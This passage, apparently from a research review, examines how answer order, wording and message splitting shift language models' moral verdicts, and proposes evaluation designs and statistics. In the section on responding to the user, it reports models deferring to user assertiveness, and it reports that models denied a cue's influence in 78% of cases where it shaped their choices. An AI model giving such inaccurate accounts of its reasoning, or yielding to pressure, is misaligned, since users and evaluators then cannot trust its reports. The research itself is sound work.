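Other changes to a prompt can affect verdicts far more than the order of the answers. In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that in the two trolley dilemmas, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave the utilitarian answer, sacrificing one person to save five, more often than GPT-4o did. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), Himmelreich repeated the experiment with four models and varied the prompt. The original prompt named the dilemma without describing it, asked "Should I pull the lever?" or the equivalent for pushing the man, and requested a "Yes or No" answer. The variants reversed this to "No or Yes", described the case in full, or asked whether the act was morally permissible. The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers, with 100 responses per cell.

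| Dilemma and model | Original | "No or Yes" | Case described | "Morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever, GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| Lever, GPT-4o mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Lever, o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Lever, o3 | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
| Pushing, GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pushing, GPT-4o mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Pushing, o3-mini | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| Pushing, o3 | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

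Himmelreich reports effects of 69 to 100 percentage points. In the table, every change of at least 69 points from the original prompt came from describing the case or asking about permissibility. Reversing the order of "Yes or No" changed the "yes" rate by at most 12 points.

In the pushing dilemma, reversing the answer order also made o3-mini and o3 refuse less often and say "no" more often, which the "yes" rate does not show. For o3-mini, refusals fell from 86% to 52% and "no" answers rose from 12% to 46%. For o3, refusals fell from 55% to 28% and "no" answers rose from 40% to 66%. A researcher who excluded refusals would conclude that o3-mini's support for pushing had fallen from 14% to 4%, even though it said "yes" twice in 100 responses with either order. The increase in "no" answers when "no" was the first option is the opposite of the position effect in most of the Claude models.

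GPT-4o's low rate in the lever dilemma reflected refusals and unclear answers, which made up 69% of its responses to the original prompt, rather than opposition to pulling the lever. Himmelreich attributes them to safety behavior triggered by the request for advice. GPT-4o mini said "yes" both to the lever question and to a version in which "yes" and "no" had swapped meanings, so its 100% rate is weak evidence of a utilitarian view.

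The variants do not all ask the same question, although Himmelreich treats them as equivalent. An act can be permissible without being what someone should do. GPT-4o mini could answer, without contradiction, that pushing the man is permissible and that one should not do it, so its jump from 7% to 92% is not necessarily an error. Describing the case also gives the model details that it otherwise has to recall. Of these changes, only reversing "Yes or No" clearly leaves the question unchanged.

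Results for the same prompt can also change over time. GPT-4o answered "yes" to the original lever question 30% of the time on March 5, 2026, and 14% on March 14, although OpenAI listed the same model version. Huang found that one measure of Sonnet 4.6's order effect fell from 18 points to 9 over seven weeks, while a measure of its total bias stayed at 27. An experimenter who runs one answer order in June and the other in August could mistake such a change for a position bias.

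### From counting inconsistencies to explaining them

Researchers knew that the format of the options affects moral verdicts before they knew which part of the format was responsible. In 2023, Scherrer and colleagues averaged over question templates and answer orders, which reduces the influence of any one format but doesn't show which part of it matters. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers could change when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". They argued that earlier studies' conclusions about models' moral judgments could not be upheld, because biases in how the options were presented had confounded the results.

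Huang's results support the warning about labels. Without reasoning, Opus 5 favored one option label over the other by 32 points when the labels were A and B, but had almost no preference when they were 1 and 2. An experimenter who changed from numbers to letters would introduce a bias unrelated to the dilemmas.

But the steadiness of the ratings shows that Oh and Demberg's criticism applies to particular ways of asking, and does not mean that models lack stable moral judgments. Few studies have varied their questions enough to distinguish an effect of question format from a lack of stable judgments. Of 14 studies of moral judgment that Huang examined, five used one fixed wording, and none tested every combination of question verb, answer order and answer labels.

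### Why answer order is no test of dissonance networks

A preference for the last option resembles recency, in which later considerations get more weight, but it depends on the order of the answers. Huang kept the text of every dilemma the same and changed only the question and the answers. Printing "no" before "yes" neither adds a consideration nor changes when one appears, so a consonance network makes no prediction about it.

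A modeler could add units for the two answers to a dissonance network and give extra input to whichever answer came last. The network would then reproduce the position bias, but only because of the added input, which would produce the same bias in a model that simply adds up reasons. The absence of a position bias is no evidence against dissonance networks either, because a judge could form a self-sustaining leaning and still report it accurately in any format.

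The two kinds of order effect also seem to vary separately. In the moral advice experiment, where the models wrote free-form replies with no printed options, the Claude, GPT and Gemini models showed similar recency across messages. In Huang's tests, only Claude models had a large position bias. The two studies used different models from each family, so this evidence is only suggestive.

The fifth prediction of dissonance networks was that order effects should be larger in close cases. According to Huang's formula, however, any constant push changes verdicts most when the stance is near zero, including a push toward a particular word or position. Larger order effects in close dilemmas therefore don't distinguish a dissonance network from a model that merely has a bias toward the word "no".

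## Whether language models and dissonance networks share a mechanism

In the moral advice experiment, all four language models gave more weight to the later consideration when the two sides came in separate messages. A dissonance network can show the same recency effect if its older input fades, but so can a judge who adds up the reasons and partly forgets the first. The match in behavior is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Better evidence would come from comparing how language models and dissonance networks compute an answer and checking whether a simpler explanation accounts for the recency effect.

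### Loops and single passes

A dissonance network settles through two-way links. In the dollar-store case, the unit for sweatshop labor weakens the verdict to buy, and the weaker verdict then weakens the unit for the cheap supplies.

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. For each new token, information passes up through the stack once, and an operation called attention lets each layer draw on earlier tokens. A causal mask prevents attention from drawing on later tokens, so the second reason can't change how the model has already processed the first. Later tokens can carry a new assessment of the first reason, but the original assessment doesn't change.

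This doesn't rule out a shared mechanism, because a stack of layers can imitate a loop. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) illustrates the standard way to do this, which is to copy all of a network's units once for each step. After the second reason arrives, the value in the one-unit network with strong self-support falls from 0.96 to 0.86 in about three steps, so a few layers could do the same calculation.

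Carrying the 0.96 over from the first reason is harder. Mozer and colleagues argue that because each new state depends on the previous one, it has to sit in a higher layer, where the lower layers that process later tokens can't access it. The model runs out of layers after enough updates.

In one example, Fred takes a day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash's footwear advice was for a river bank, but its later answer was that the same bank very likely had an ATM. Earlier work on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, found that its lower layers still mixed both meanings of "bank" after its deeper layers had settled on the river. A self-sustaining leaning would have kept the river interpretation in place. Newer models make this mistake much less often, though, and it concerns a word's meaning rather than a moral judgment.

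### When a model reads its own reasoning

The comparison is more promising when a model reasons at length, because each conclusion it writes returns to its first layer as input. A leaning in the earlier text can then affect what the model writes next, which creates a real feedback loop.

This loop still differs from settling because the model adds text without changing what it has already written. A dissonance network replaces an activation of 0.96 with 0.89, whereas the sentence "buying seems fine" stays in a reasoning trace even after the model retracts it. A model may also fail to use what it has written. In a guessing game described by Mozer and colleagues, Gemini 3 Thinking chose 42 as its secret number, then answered "lower" when the user guessed 42.

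There is little evidence that written reasoning settles the way a dissonance network does. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports a high correlation between models' beliefs before and after step-by-step reasoning, and suggests that the reasoning often rationalizes the initial belief. But the correlation would also be high if the initial belief was usually sound and the reasoning confirmed it.

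A better test would start half the reasoning traces with a leaning toward buying and half with a leaning against. The experimenter would stop each trace at several points and have fresh copies of the model rate both reasons from there. If the model settles like a network with a self-sustaining leaning, the ratings should shift toward the inserted leaning by smaller and smaller amounts, and the two halves should end with different ratings. If the model simply weighs the reasons again, the ratings of the two halves should converge.

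Future models may be more like dissonance networks. Mozer and colleagues describe transformer designs that feed activity from deep layers back to shallow ones at every step, and note that one of them may have attractors.

### Attention to late positions

The architecture itself might cause recency effects, if it gives late text more influence. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) identifies three forces that don't all favor the same positions.

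The causal mask favors early text, because early tokens can reach the end of the text by more routes. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives the size of this advantage for a simplified transformer in which every token attends equally to all the tokens available to it. With *H* layers, the influence of a token at position *x*, where 0 is the start of the text and 1 is the end, is

(ln(1/*x*))^(*H*−1) / (*H*−1)!

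Every position has the same influence with one layer. With two, a token a tenth of the way through the sequence has an influence of 2.3, about 22 times the 0.11 of a token nine-tenths of the way through.

The other two forces favor late text. Residual connections carry each token's representation past the attention step unchanged, so information tends to stay at its original position, and many positional encodings give more weight to nearby tokens. Together, the forces often produce a U-shaped pattern, in which tokens at the beginning and end have more influence than those in the middle. Herasimchyk and colleagues compared their theory with the measured influence of tokens in trained models. Its average error was 0.09, against 0.62 for a theory that includes only attention.

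A U-shape doesn't clearly predict recency in a short dilemma, because the first consideration comes near the start of the conversation and the second near the end. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) found more recency than primacy in short texts, even after scrambling the words. However, recency was stronger for function words such as "the", while content words, which reasons mainly depend on, showed more primacy.

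Conversations provide more direct evidence. In one task from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), models received new documents at each turn and summarized them. In the eighth summary, 20% of the citations were to documents from the last turn, compared with 8% for those from turns 2 and 3. Documents from the first turn were also cited more often than those from the middle turns, and the pattern was typically weaker in more capable models.

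Position could therefore contribute to recency across messages, especially since the model's reply separates the two considerations. It could also explain why order hardly mattered within one message, where the considerations were next to each other. But the architecture doesn't determine which order effect a model shows, or whether it shows one. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), models trained to imitate a Bayesian assistant gave recommendations that did not depend on the order of the evidence. Other models show primacy, as in the test with scientific evidence. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* also found that balanced evidence changed a model's prior belief less when the items supporting that belief came first.

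### Losing track of the case

Tennant and colleagues suggest in a footnote that recency might reflect the failure of state tracking that Mozer and colleagues describe. A model that loses its earlier assessment would have to rely more on whatever is new.

This explanation is weak for a dilemma between two reasons. Both reasons remain in the text, and Mozer and colleagues themselves emphasize that transformers often look back at the input instead of tracking a state. Adding the weights of two reasons also requires no intermediate state. The explanation is more plausible for a long case with many corrections, where the model has to work out which facts still hold.

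The four models in the moral advice experiment also ran with their default thinking modes, which let them write an assessment of both sides before replying, but they still showed recency. This counts against the explanation, although the models from two of the three companies could adjust how much they thought and may have thought very little about some dilemmas.

### Too much weight on new information

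A model might remember the first reason perfectly well and still give it less weight once the second arrives. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this with a formula. In terms of log-odds, it is

new = (1 + *a*) × old + *φ*

where *φ* is the push from the latest message. An ideal Bayesian has *a* = 0, which makes the order irrelevant. If *a* is −0.2 and the two reasons push by +1 and −1, a model that starts undecided ends at −0.2 when the reason for buying comes first and at +0.2 when it comes last. The paper predicts an effect in this direction, based on fits to single messages.

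The formula has the same form as fading input, so it describes recency without explaining it. It does show that an error can produce recency only if it makes the older item lose weight relative to the newer one. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* reports that models overreact to evidence, but doubling the push from every item wouldn't create an order effect, since +2 and −2 would still cancel.

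Order can also matter in tasks where the model has no user to agree with, so sycophancy is an unlikely cause there. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) gave a language model and a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method, the same observations in different orders. The Gaussian process always reached the same final state, but the language model did not. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) found that models' predictions depend on the order of evidence even when that order carries no information, and that averaging predictions over several orders improves them. These results show that models are sensitive to order, but not that they generally favor the latest item.

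### Responding to the user

The model may also favor the point the user raised last because it infers that the user cares most about it, or because training taught it to go along with the latest message. These explanations are easy to confuse, but the inference should change if the order means nothing, whereas a habit from training might not.

*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested roughly whether it matters if conflicting answers arrive in one message or two. A model answered a multiple-choice question and then saw another model's answer and reasoning, either as a follow-up from the user or side by side with its own answer in a single prompt. Seven of the eight models accepted the other answer more often as a follow-up. Llama 4 Maverick accepted it 65% of the time as a follow-up and 41% side by side. GPT-4o mini accepted it less often as a follow-up, at 38% compared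 with 46%.

The phrasing of the follow-up mattered even more. Models adopted a bare answer 24% of the time on average when the user asked them to assess it, but 85% of the time when the user said "The answer should be C". The second message adds no argument, so the models were responding to the user's assertiveness. They may have deferred to it, or treated it as a sign that the user knew the answer.

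Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that such results exaggerate the role of the user. They added a false claim to factual questions and varied who made it. Four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, also followed claims from other sources, and they followed sources that seemed credible much more often than they followed the user. However, an unsupported claim had more influence when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

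The same researchers told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The difference in audience had little effect, which suggests that the models weren't agreeing to please a reader. But both versions also said the score depended only on factual correctness, which may have suppressed any tendency to please.

Models that agreed more with users were also more open to other information. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's suggestion 27% of the time, while the rates for Claude Sonnet 5 were 78% and 98%. In open models, removing a small set of weights that supported deference to users also made the models update less on reliable sources. If models behave similarly when giving moral advice, much of their apparent agreement with the latest message could come from relying too heavily on new information, whoever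 provides it.

### An audit with cues in both directions

If models simply followed the cues in a prompt, each cue should move their answers toward the option it favors. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They posed each choice without a cue, with a cue toward one option, and with a matching cue toward the other. The cues included a user's preference ("I personally would prefer to save [group A]"), an emotional appeal, a survey result and three worked examples.

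The choices came from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias; DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday moral problems; and a triage task about which group of people to save.

| Benchmark | Average shift from a cue | Average shift when rerunning without a cue | Significant effects that went against the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 15.0 points | 1.1 points | 17.7% |
| BBQ | 17.7 points | 1.7 points | 10.5% |
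| DailyDilemmas | 12.3 points | 2.5 points | 0.2% |

In one triage case, DeepSeek had to choose between saving five young people and six old people. It saved the old by default, but a cue to favor the old led it to save the young in six of eight trials. In their written reasoning, models often described such reversals as fair or as avoiding discrimination.

These reversals rule out a blanket tendency to agree, but they are weaker evidence about moral advice. Many came from GPT-5.2 without reasoning, where about three-quarters of the significant effects on triage and BBQ went against the cue. Surveys and vague evidence caused reversals most often. DailyDilemmas had almost no reversals, and it is the benchmark closest to the moral advice experiment. Half of that experiment's cases came from a subset also called DailyDilemmas. A tendency to agree could therefore still explain recency in the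 moral advice experiment.

Reasoning reduced the effect of social pressure, such as the user's preference or an emotional appeal, by an average of 65% on triage and by much less on BBQ. It more than tripled the effect of worked examples on both. The reasoning traces suggest that models discounted social pressure on principle but treated the examples as clues to a hidden rule.

The two explanations involving the user therefore make different predictions. Reasoning should weaken the recency effect if the effect is a response to social pressure, but could strengthen it if the model is inferring what the order means. The models in the moral advice experiment showed recency with thinking turned on, which slightly favors the inference explanation, but nobody has repeated that experiment with thinking turned off.

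Asking the models why they favored the later point is unlikely to help. When Blandfort and colleagues asked about choices that had gone against a cue, the models identified the cue but, in 78% of cases, denied that it had affected them.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Four changes to the two-message experiment would produce different results depending on which explanation is correct. The table gives the expected change in recency, except in the last column, where both considerations are in one message and recency is already small. The last row assumes a network in which older input fades and a written leaning protects the first side.

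| Explanation | Say that the order is random | Attribute the points to two other people | Use a neutral middle reply | Put neutral text between the points in one message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention favors late positions | no change | no change | no change at equal length | recency appears |
| The model loses track of the case | no change | no change | larger | little change |
| New information gets too much weight | no change | no change | little change | little change |
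| The last point seems most important to the user | disappears | smaller | smaller | little change |
| The model agrees with the latest message | little change | smaller | smaller if it was yielding to an objection | little change |
| Dissonance network with fading input | no change | no change | larger | recency appears |

The user could tell the model that the order is random by writing in the first message that a coin flip decided which of two points to mention first. But this also reveals that a second point is coming, which might make the model hold back its advice. The first message in a control group should therefore mention that a second point is coming but leave out the coin flip. The experimenter should also check that the model can work out what the coin flip implies, because if it ignores the statement, its answers won't change whichever explanation is correct.

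In the second test, the user could say that one friend mentioned the supplies and another mentioned the sweatshops. The friends should sound equally credible and swap points in half the conversations, because Shapira and colleagues found that credibility strongly affects how much models update.

Replacing the model's reply with a neutral one such as "Noted" would remove its advice from the conversation. The neutral reply should be as long as the original, because a shorter one would also bring the first consideration closer to the verdict. Samanta and colleagues used neutral acknowledgments in one condition but also changed how the user spoke, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reply. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) found that altering a model's past replies changed later outcomes even after controlling for length. But *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026)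 found that models often did about as well without their earlier replies, and that removing those replies partly restored performance in multi-turn math.

The distance test would put several hundred neutral words between the two considerations in one message, while keeping the second the same distance from the question. If a recency effect appeared, late position would be enough to cause it. If not, the effect would probably come from the separate turns or the reply between them.

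More than one explanation may be right, so the size of each change matters as well as its direction. For example, if telling the model that the order is random halved the recency effect, inference about the user could account for about half of it. If a neutral reply increased recency and neutral text produced it, that would support a dissonance network with fading input, although a position bias combined with poor tracking would give the same result. The guilt ratings already count against a dissonance network, since asking for an interim rating increased recency instead of protecting the side that came first.

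## How to design an evaluation when order matters

To learn how a model weighs two values, an evaluator needs to measure how much order changes the verdict and avoid mistaking an order effect for a value. Neither requires knowing what causes order effects. The design below does both for a set of dilemmas like the dollar-store case, each with one reason for an action and one reason against it.

### Sixteen versions of one dilemma

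Four features of the presentation can each take two forms.

| Feature | First form | Second form |
|---|---|---|
| Order of considerations | reason for buying first | reason against buying first |
| Order of answers | "buy them" printed first | "leave them" printed first |
| Number of messages | both considerations in one | one consideration in each |
| Interim judgment | none | a rating after the first consideration |

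Combining these four factors, each with two options, gives 16 versions. In one version, the first message describes the event and the cheap supplies, and the model rates from 0 to 100 how strongly it would recommend buying. A second message mentions the sweatshops, and the final question lists "leave them" above "buy them". Phrases like these are safer answer options than "yes" and "no", because several Claude models favor the word "no" regardless of which choice it stands for.

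In the two-message versions without an interim judgment, the experimenter has to control the model's first reply, because a model that writes freely will usually give advice, which amounts to an interim judgment. The experimenter could instead ask something irrelevant to the verdict, such as whether the message mentions a date. The versions with and without an interim judgment would then both have one extra question and one short answer.

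Four of the 16 versions include a request for an interim rating within a single message. The model reads the whole message before it writes anything, so it can rate the first consideration separately but can't judge the case before seeing the second. These are the first versions to drop on a small budget.

| Versions per dilemma | What to drop | What the experimenter can no longer learn |
|---|---|---|
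| 16 | nothing | |
| 12 | interim ratings within one message | whether rating one side first matters once the model has read both |
| 6 | one answer order per dilemma | how much answer order affects a particular dilemma |
| 4 | the remaining interim ratings | whether an interim judgment changes the order effect |
| 2 | one of the message formats | whether splitting the message matters |

From the third row down, "buy them" is the first answer listed in every version of half the dilemmas, and the second in every version of the other half. A preference for the first answer then shifts a dilemma's verdict the same way in both orders of considerations, so it largely cancels when the experimenter subtracts one order's verdict from the other's.

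An evaluation should test both orders of the considerations even on a small budget, because it can't measure an order effect with only one. If it can include only two versions, both should use the message format that users will encounter. Telling the model to be impartial doesn't replace testing both orders, since such prompts did little to reduce the order effect in guilt ratings.

If money allows, one more version should keep the order and change only the wording, to show whether order matters more than any small edit. Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024), in *Right vs. Right*, asked 20 models about 1,730 dilemmas using two prompts, each with the actions in both orders. One prompt had the model choose between two actions, and the other asked whether the first action was better than the second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the same action in both orders of the first prompt in 96.1% of dilemmas,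 but across all four versions in only 82.7%. Some of this gap is expected, because four answers can never agree more often than two of them do. Even so, testing only the order of the actions would have made the model look more consistent than it was.

### Four considerations

Two considerations can be presented in two orders, and four in 24. An evaluation seldom needs to include all 24, because four well-chosen orders can balance the most important features.

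| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Order 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Order 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Order 4 | D | A | C | B |

A balanced set of orders puts each consideration in each position once and directly after each of the others once. Rotating the list (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC) balances position but not which consideration follows which, since B comes directly after A in three of the four orders. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) rotates the four answers in a values test this way, which cancels a preference for a particular position but not an effect of reading one option right after another.

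Suppose A and B are reasons for buying, and C and D are reasons against. Order 1 gives both reasons for buying first, and order 3 is its reverse. Orders 2 and 4 alternate between reasons for and against, and are also the reverse of each other. Comparing orders 1 and 3 measures the order effect when each side's reasons are grouped together, and comparing orders 2 and 4 shows whether the effect shrinks when they alternate.

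The balance holds over the whole set, but in any one dilemma a strong reason might gain from its place in order 1. For each dilemma, the experimenter should therefore randomly label the two reasons on one side A and B, and the two on the other side C and D.

### Why flip rates mislead

A flip rate mixes the effect of order with disagreement that would have occurred anyway. Suppose a model recommends buying with probability p₁ in one order and p₂ in the other, and each run is independent. The verdicts differ if the model recommends buying in the first order only or in the second order only:

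flip rate = p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁) = p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂

Two runs of the first order disagree with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁), and two runs of the second with probability 2p₂(1 − p₂). The average of the two is

average repeat disagreement = p₁ + p₂ − p₁² − p₂²

Subtracting this from the flip rate leaves

flip rate − average repeat disagreement = (p₁ − p₂)²

If a model recommends one of two options with probability 0.9 in one order and 0.7 in the other, the flip rate between orders is 34%. Two runs in the same order disagree 18% of the time in the first order and 42% in the second, an average of 30%. Order has shifted the probability by 20 points but added only 4 points to the flip rate, and a 10-point shift would add only 1. Reporting 34% as the effect of order would greatly exaggerate it, while reporting the 4-point excess would make a substantial shift look trivial.

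The signed difference avoids both errors. It is the share of runs that recommend the action when the reason for it comes last, minus the share when that reason comes first. A positive number means recency and a negative one means primacy. In the example, the difference is either +20 or −20 points, and the flip rate doesn't show which.

An average signed difference can hide effects that cancel. If order moves half the dilemmas 20 points toward the later reason and the other half 20 points toward the earlier one, the average is zero. Singh (2026) found similar canceling in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, which compared two methods of compressing the same model. Their scores on 1,000 math problems differed by only 0.58 points, but 9.1% of answers were right only with the first method and 8.5% were right only with the second. Singh recommends reporting these item-level changes beside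 the net difference.

The item-level reversal rate can be used to estimate the size of order effects if the experimenter also knows the repeat disagreement, which is how often verdicts differ when the same version is run twice. The square root of the reversal rate's excess over the repeat disagreement gives the typical size of the shift in either direction, even if the shifts average zero. An excess of 4 percentage points, for example, means a typical shift of 20 points (√0.04 = 0.2). Gemini 2.5 Pro reversed 22.3% of its verdicts in the moral advice experiment. If its repeat disagreement was 18%, the typical shift was about 21 points, but if it was 22%, the typical shift was only about 5. The experiment ran each version once, so there is no way to tell which estimate is closer.

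A low flip rate shows only that a model's judgments are consistent. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) assesses validity separately, for example by testing whether a judgment holds up against the user's premises.

### More dilemmas or more runs

An experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is 2.8 times its standard error, the multiple that *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses. Near 50%, a single yes-or-no verdict has a variance of 0.25. The difference between two shares, each based on *n* independent answers, therefore has a standard error of √(0.5/*n*). Detecting a shift of 10 points requires

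2.8 × √(0.5/*n*) = 0.10, so *n* = 392

or about 390 answers per order. A 5-point shift takes four times as many, about 1,570.

This calculation treats the answers in the two orders as unrelated. If the same dilemmas appear in both orders, those whose verdict stays the same add nothing to the difference, and the experiment needs fewer dilemmas. Detecting a 10-point shift then takes about 28² × (flip rate − 0.01) dilemmas, or roughly 150 at a flip rate of 20%. Singh makes a similar correction when comparing a compressed model with the original. The flip rate is therefore useful for planning the experiment, even though it is a poor measure of the order effect.

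The answers must come from different dilemmas if the conclusion is to cover dilemmas in general. Running the dollar-store case 390 times in each order would measure the order effect in the dollar-store case very well, but other dilemmas might show a larger effect or the opposite one. Suppose the shift varies between dilemmas with a standard deviation of 20 points, and repeat disagreement is 20%. The squared standard error of the average shift is then

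(0.04 + 0.20 / runs per order) / number of dilemmas

The table applies this to three ways of spending 1,000 answers per order.

| Dilemmas | Runs of each, per order | Standard error of the average shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.5 points |

More runs shrink only the second term in the formula, while more dilemmas shrink both. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much repeated runs improve the precision of coding scores, using 16 models and 99 problems. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most, because the models usually either passed a problem on every run or failed it on every run. Repetition would help more with close dilemmas, where a model's answers vary more.

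A large number of answers can therefore make results look more precise than they are. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 225 scenarios with two legitimate options, and ran each scenario 30 or 50 times at temperature 0. Each model gave between 6,338 and 11,200 usable answers. But because a model nearly always gave the same answer when a scenario was repeated, the researchers calculate that the median model's answers were equivalent to only about 227 independent ones. They therefore based their analysis on scenarios rather than runs.

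Some of those runs would have been more useful with the options reversed. Each scenario always presented its options in the same order, and the option that counted toward the score came second in 91.5% of the 141 scenarios that the researchers could classify automatically. A pilot study had found no substantial order effect, but its records don't include the sample size or effect sizes.

Didenko and colleagues found that the models kept broadly the same ranking across roles, topics, languages and temperatures. This is weak evidence against a position bias, because a model that favored the second option would score high in every condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second on both value scales in every role. It also tended to choose the last-printed answer in the yes-or-no tests described earlier, so its high scores may partly reflect the order of the options. The researchers plan to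 rerun some of the models in both orders.

Running every version two or three times is still worthwhile, because repeat disagreement can't be measured from a single run. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs were enough to estimate it. An appendix to *Brittlebench* (2026) derives a formula that splits the variation in a model's scores into parts due to the item, the presentation and the run. The same split would suit an experiment on order. With 400 dilemmas and two runs of each version, the full design takes 12,800 conversations and the four-version design takes 3,200.

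If the model answers in free text and a judge model rates the replies, the judge adds its own errors. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that adding judges, unlike adding items, removes a judge's tendency to favor particular systems. This bias matters less when measuring an order effect, because it is present in both orders and mostly cancels. But a judge that reads the considerations in the same order as the model could add its own order effect, so it should see them in a fixed order or not at all.

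### Claims that order has no effect

A claim that order has no important effect needs a limit, set in advance, on how large an effect counts as negligible, like the one for small talk in the moral advice experiment. The usual test is an equivalence test, made up of two one-sided tests, one checking that the effect is below the upper limit and the other that it is above the lower limit. Passing both at the 5% level is the same as having a 90% confidence interval entirely between the limits.

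Suppose the limits are 5 points in either direction and the estimated order effect is 1 point toward recency. With a standard error of 2 points, the interval runs from −2.3 to +4.3, so the experimenter can call the effect negligible. With a standard error of 4 points, it runs from −5.6 to +7.6. The experiment is then inconclusive, because the effect is neither significantly different from zero nor demonstrably small.

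Equivalence tests need large samples. If order has no effect and the flip rate is 20%, a test with 5-point limits needs about 690 dilemmas to have an 80% chance of passing. Singh's planning formula gives about 500, but with 500 the chance is only 60%. If the true effect is small but not zero, the test needs more than 690.

The limits should be based on how large a difference matters in practice. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set them at 5 points because the differences it considered important were 30 to 48 points, and it also reported results for limits of 3 and 7 points. For order effects, the limit should at least be smaller than any effect that the same study treats as a problem. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original and found that none had a numerical limit set in advance.

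Some papers, such as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), instead report the narrowest limits their data would support. These limits are informative, but *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* warns that they only rule out effects larger than the limits. They don't establish equivalence, because nobody decided beforehand which effects were too small to matter.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a statistically significant effect is large. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* found significant differences between asking questions in one continuing chat and asking them separately, but attributes these differences mostly to its large number of observations.

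### When to average over orders

Suppose one model recommends buying in 60% of runs, whether the reason for buying comes first or last. Another recommends it in 90% of runs when that reason comes last and 30% when it comes first. Both average 60%. The average is a sensible measure of which value a model favors in general, because it stops the experimenter's choice of order from deciding the result. But a user has one conversation, in one order, and the second model may behave very differently there from its average.

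The average also gives both orders equal weight, but real users may use one more often than the other. If 80% of them mention the reason for buying first, the second model will recommend buying in 42% of conversations (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 90%), not 60%. Developers who want to predict how a model will behave in use need to know how often each order occurs.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* found that averaging can also change the apparent structure of a model's values. This counterbalanced study tested whether five models' choices fit a ranking of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty and sanctity. A ranking must be transitive, so if a model judges a breach of fairness worse than a breach of loyalty, and the breach of loyalty worse than a breach of sanctity, it must also judge the breach of fairness worse than the breach of sanctity.

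Seven principles make 21 pairs. The experimenters used six sets of violations, ranging from most to least severe, and presented every pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of sampling answers, so they didn't have to deal with repeated samples disagreeing.

In 36 of the 60 sets, the model followed a single ranking with a probability of at least 50% for every pair. Only eight sets reached 90% for every pair. Reversing the order within pairs changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one comparison for Grok, physically harming someone went from the worst violation to the second least bad.

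When the results were averaged over severity and order, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. The paper calls this an artifact and says the combined rankings matched none of the individual ones, but GPT-5.2's combined ranking is identical to its ranking in both orders at the fourth level of severity. For the other models, the combined result alone would have made their values look much more stable than they were.

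A position bias can look like a ranking. If an experimenter presents every pair in the order of one fixed list, a model that always answers "1" will appear to rank the principles as the list does. Reversing the pairs will reverse the ranking. Llama 4's rankings under the two orders are almost opposites at the fifth level of severity. Transitive choices in a single order are therefore weak evidence that a model ranks values.

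The study averaged over severity and order at once, so its combined rankings may reflect real preferences that a position bias had hidden, or they may be a product of mixing different cases. Averaging the two orders within each level of severity before testing for transitivity would help to tell these apart. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar procedure in its tests of moral judgment, calculating each effect separately for each answer order, averaging the two, and keeping the separate results to check reliability. It also averages log-odds, which distorts the preference less than averaging percentages does when a model is very decisive.

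Researchers also have to decide what to do with dilemmas where the verdict depends on the order. When Yuan and colleagues measured the models' values, they kept only dilemmas on which a model gave the same answer to all four prompts. They report that models chose truth over loyalty 93% of the time in these dilemmas. This figure probably overstates the preference, because close cases are the most likely to be excluded.

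*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) handles such cases better. It tests whether models prefer their own earlier answer to alternatives written by others, and presents every pair in both orders. A pair scores +1 if the model chooses its own answer in both orders, −1 if it chooses the alternative in both, and 0 if its choice changes with the order. The average includes the zeros, so inconsistent choices move the measured preference toward zero.

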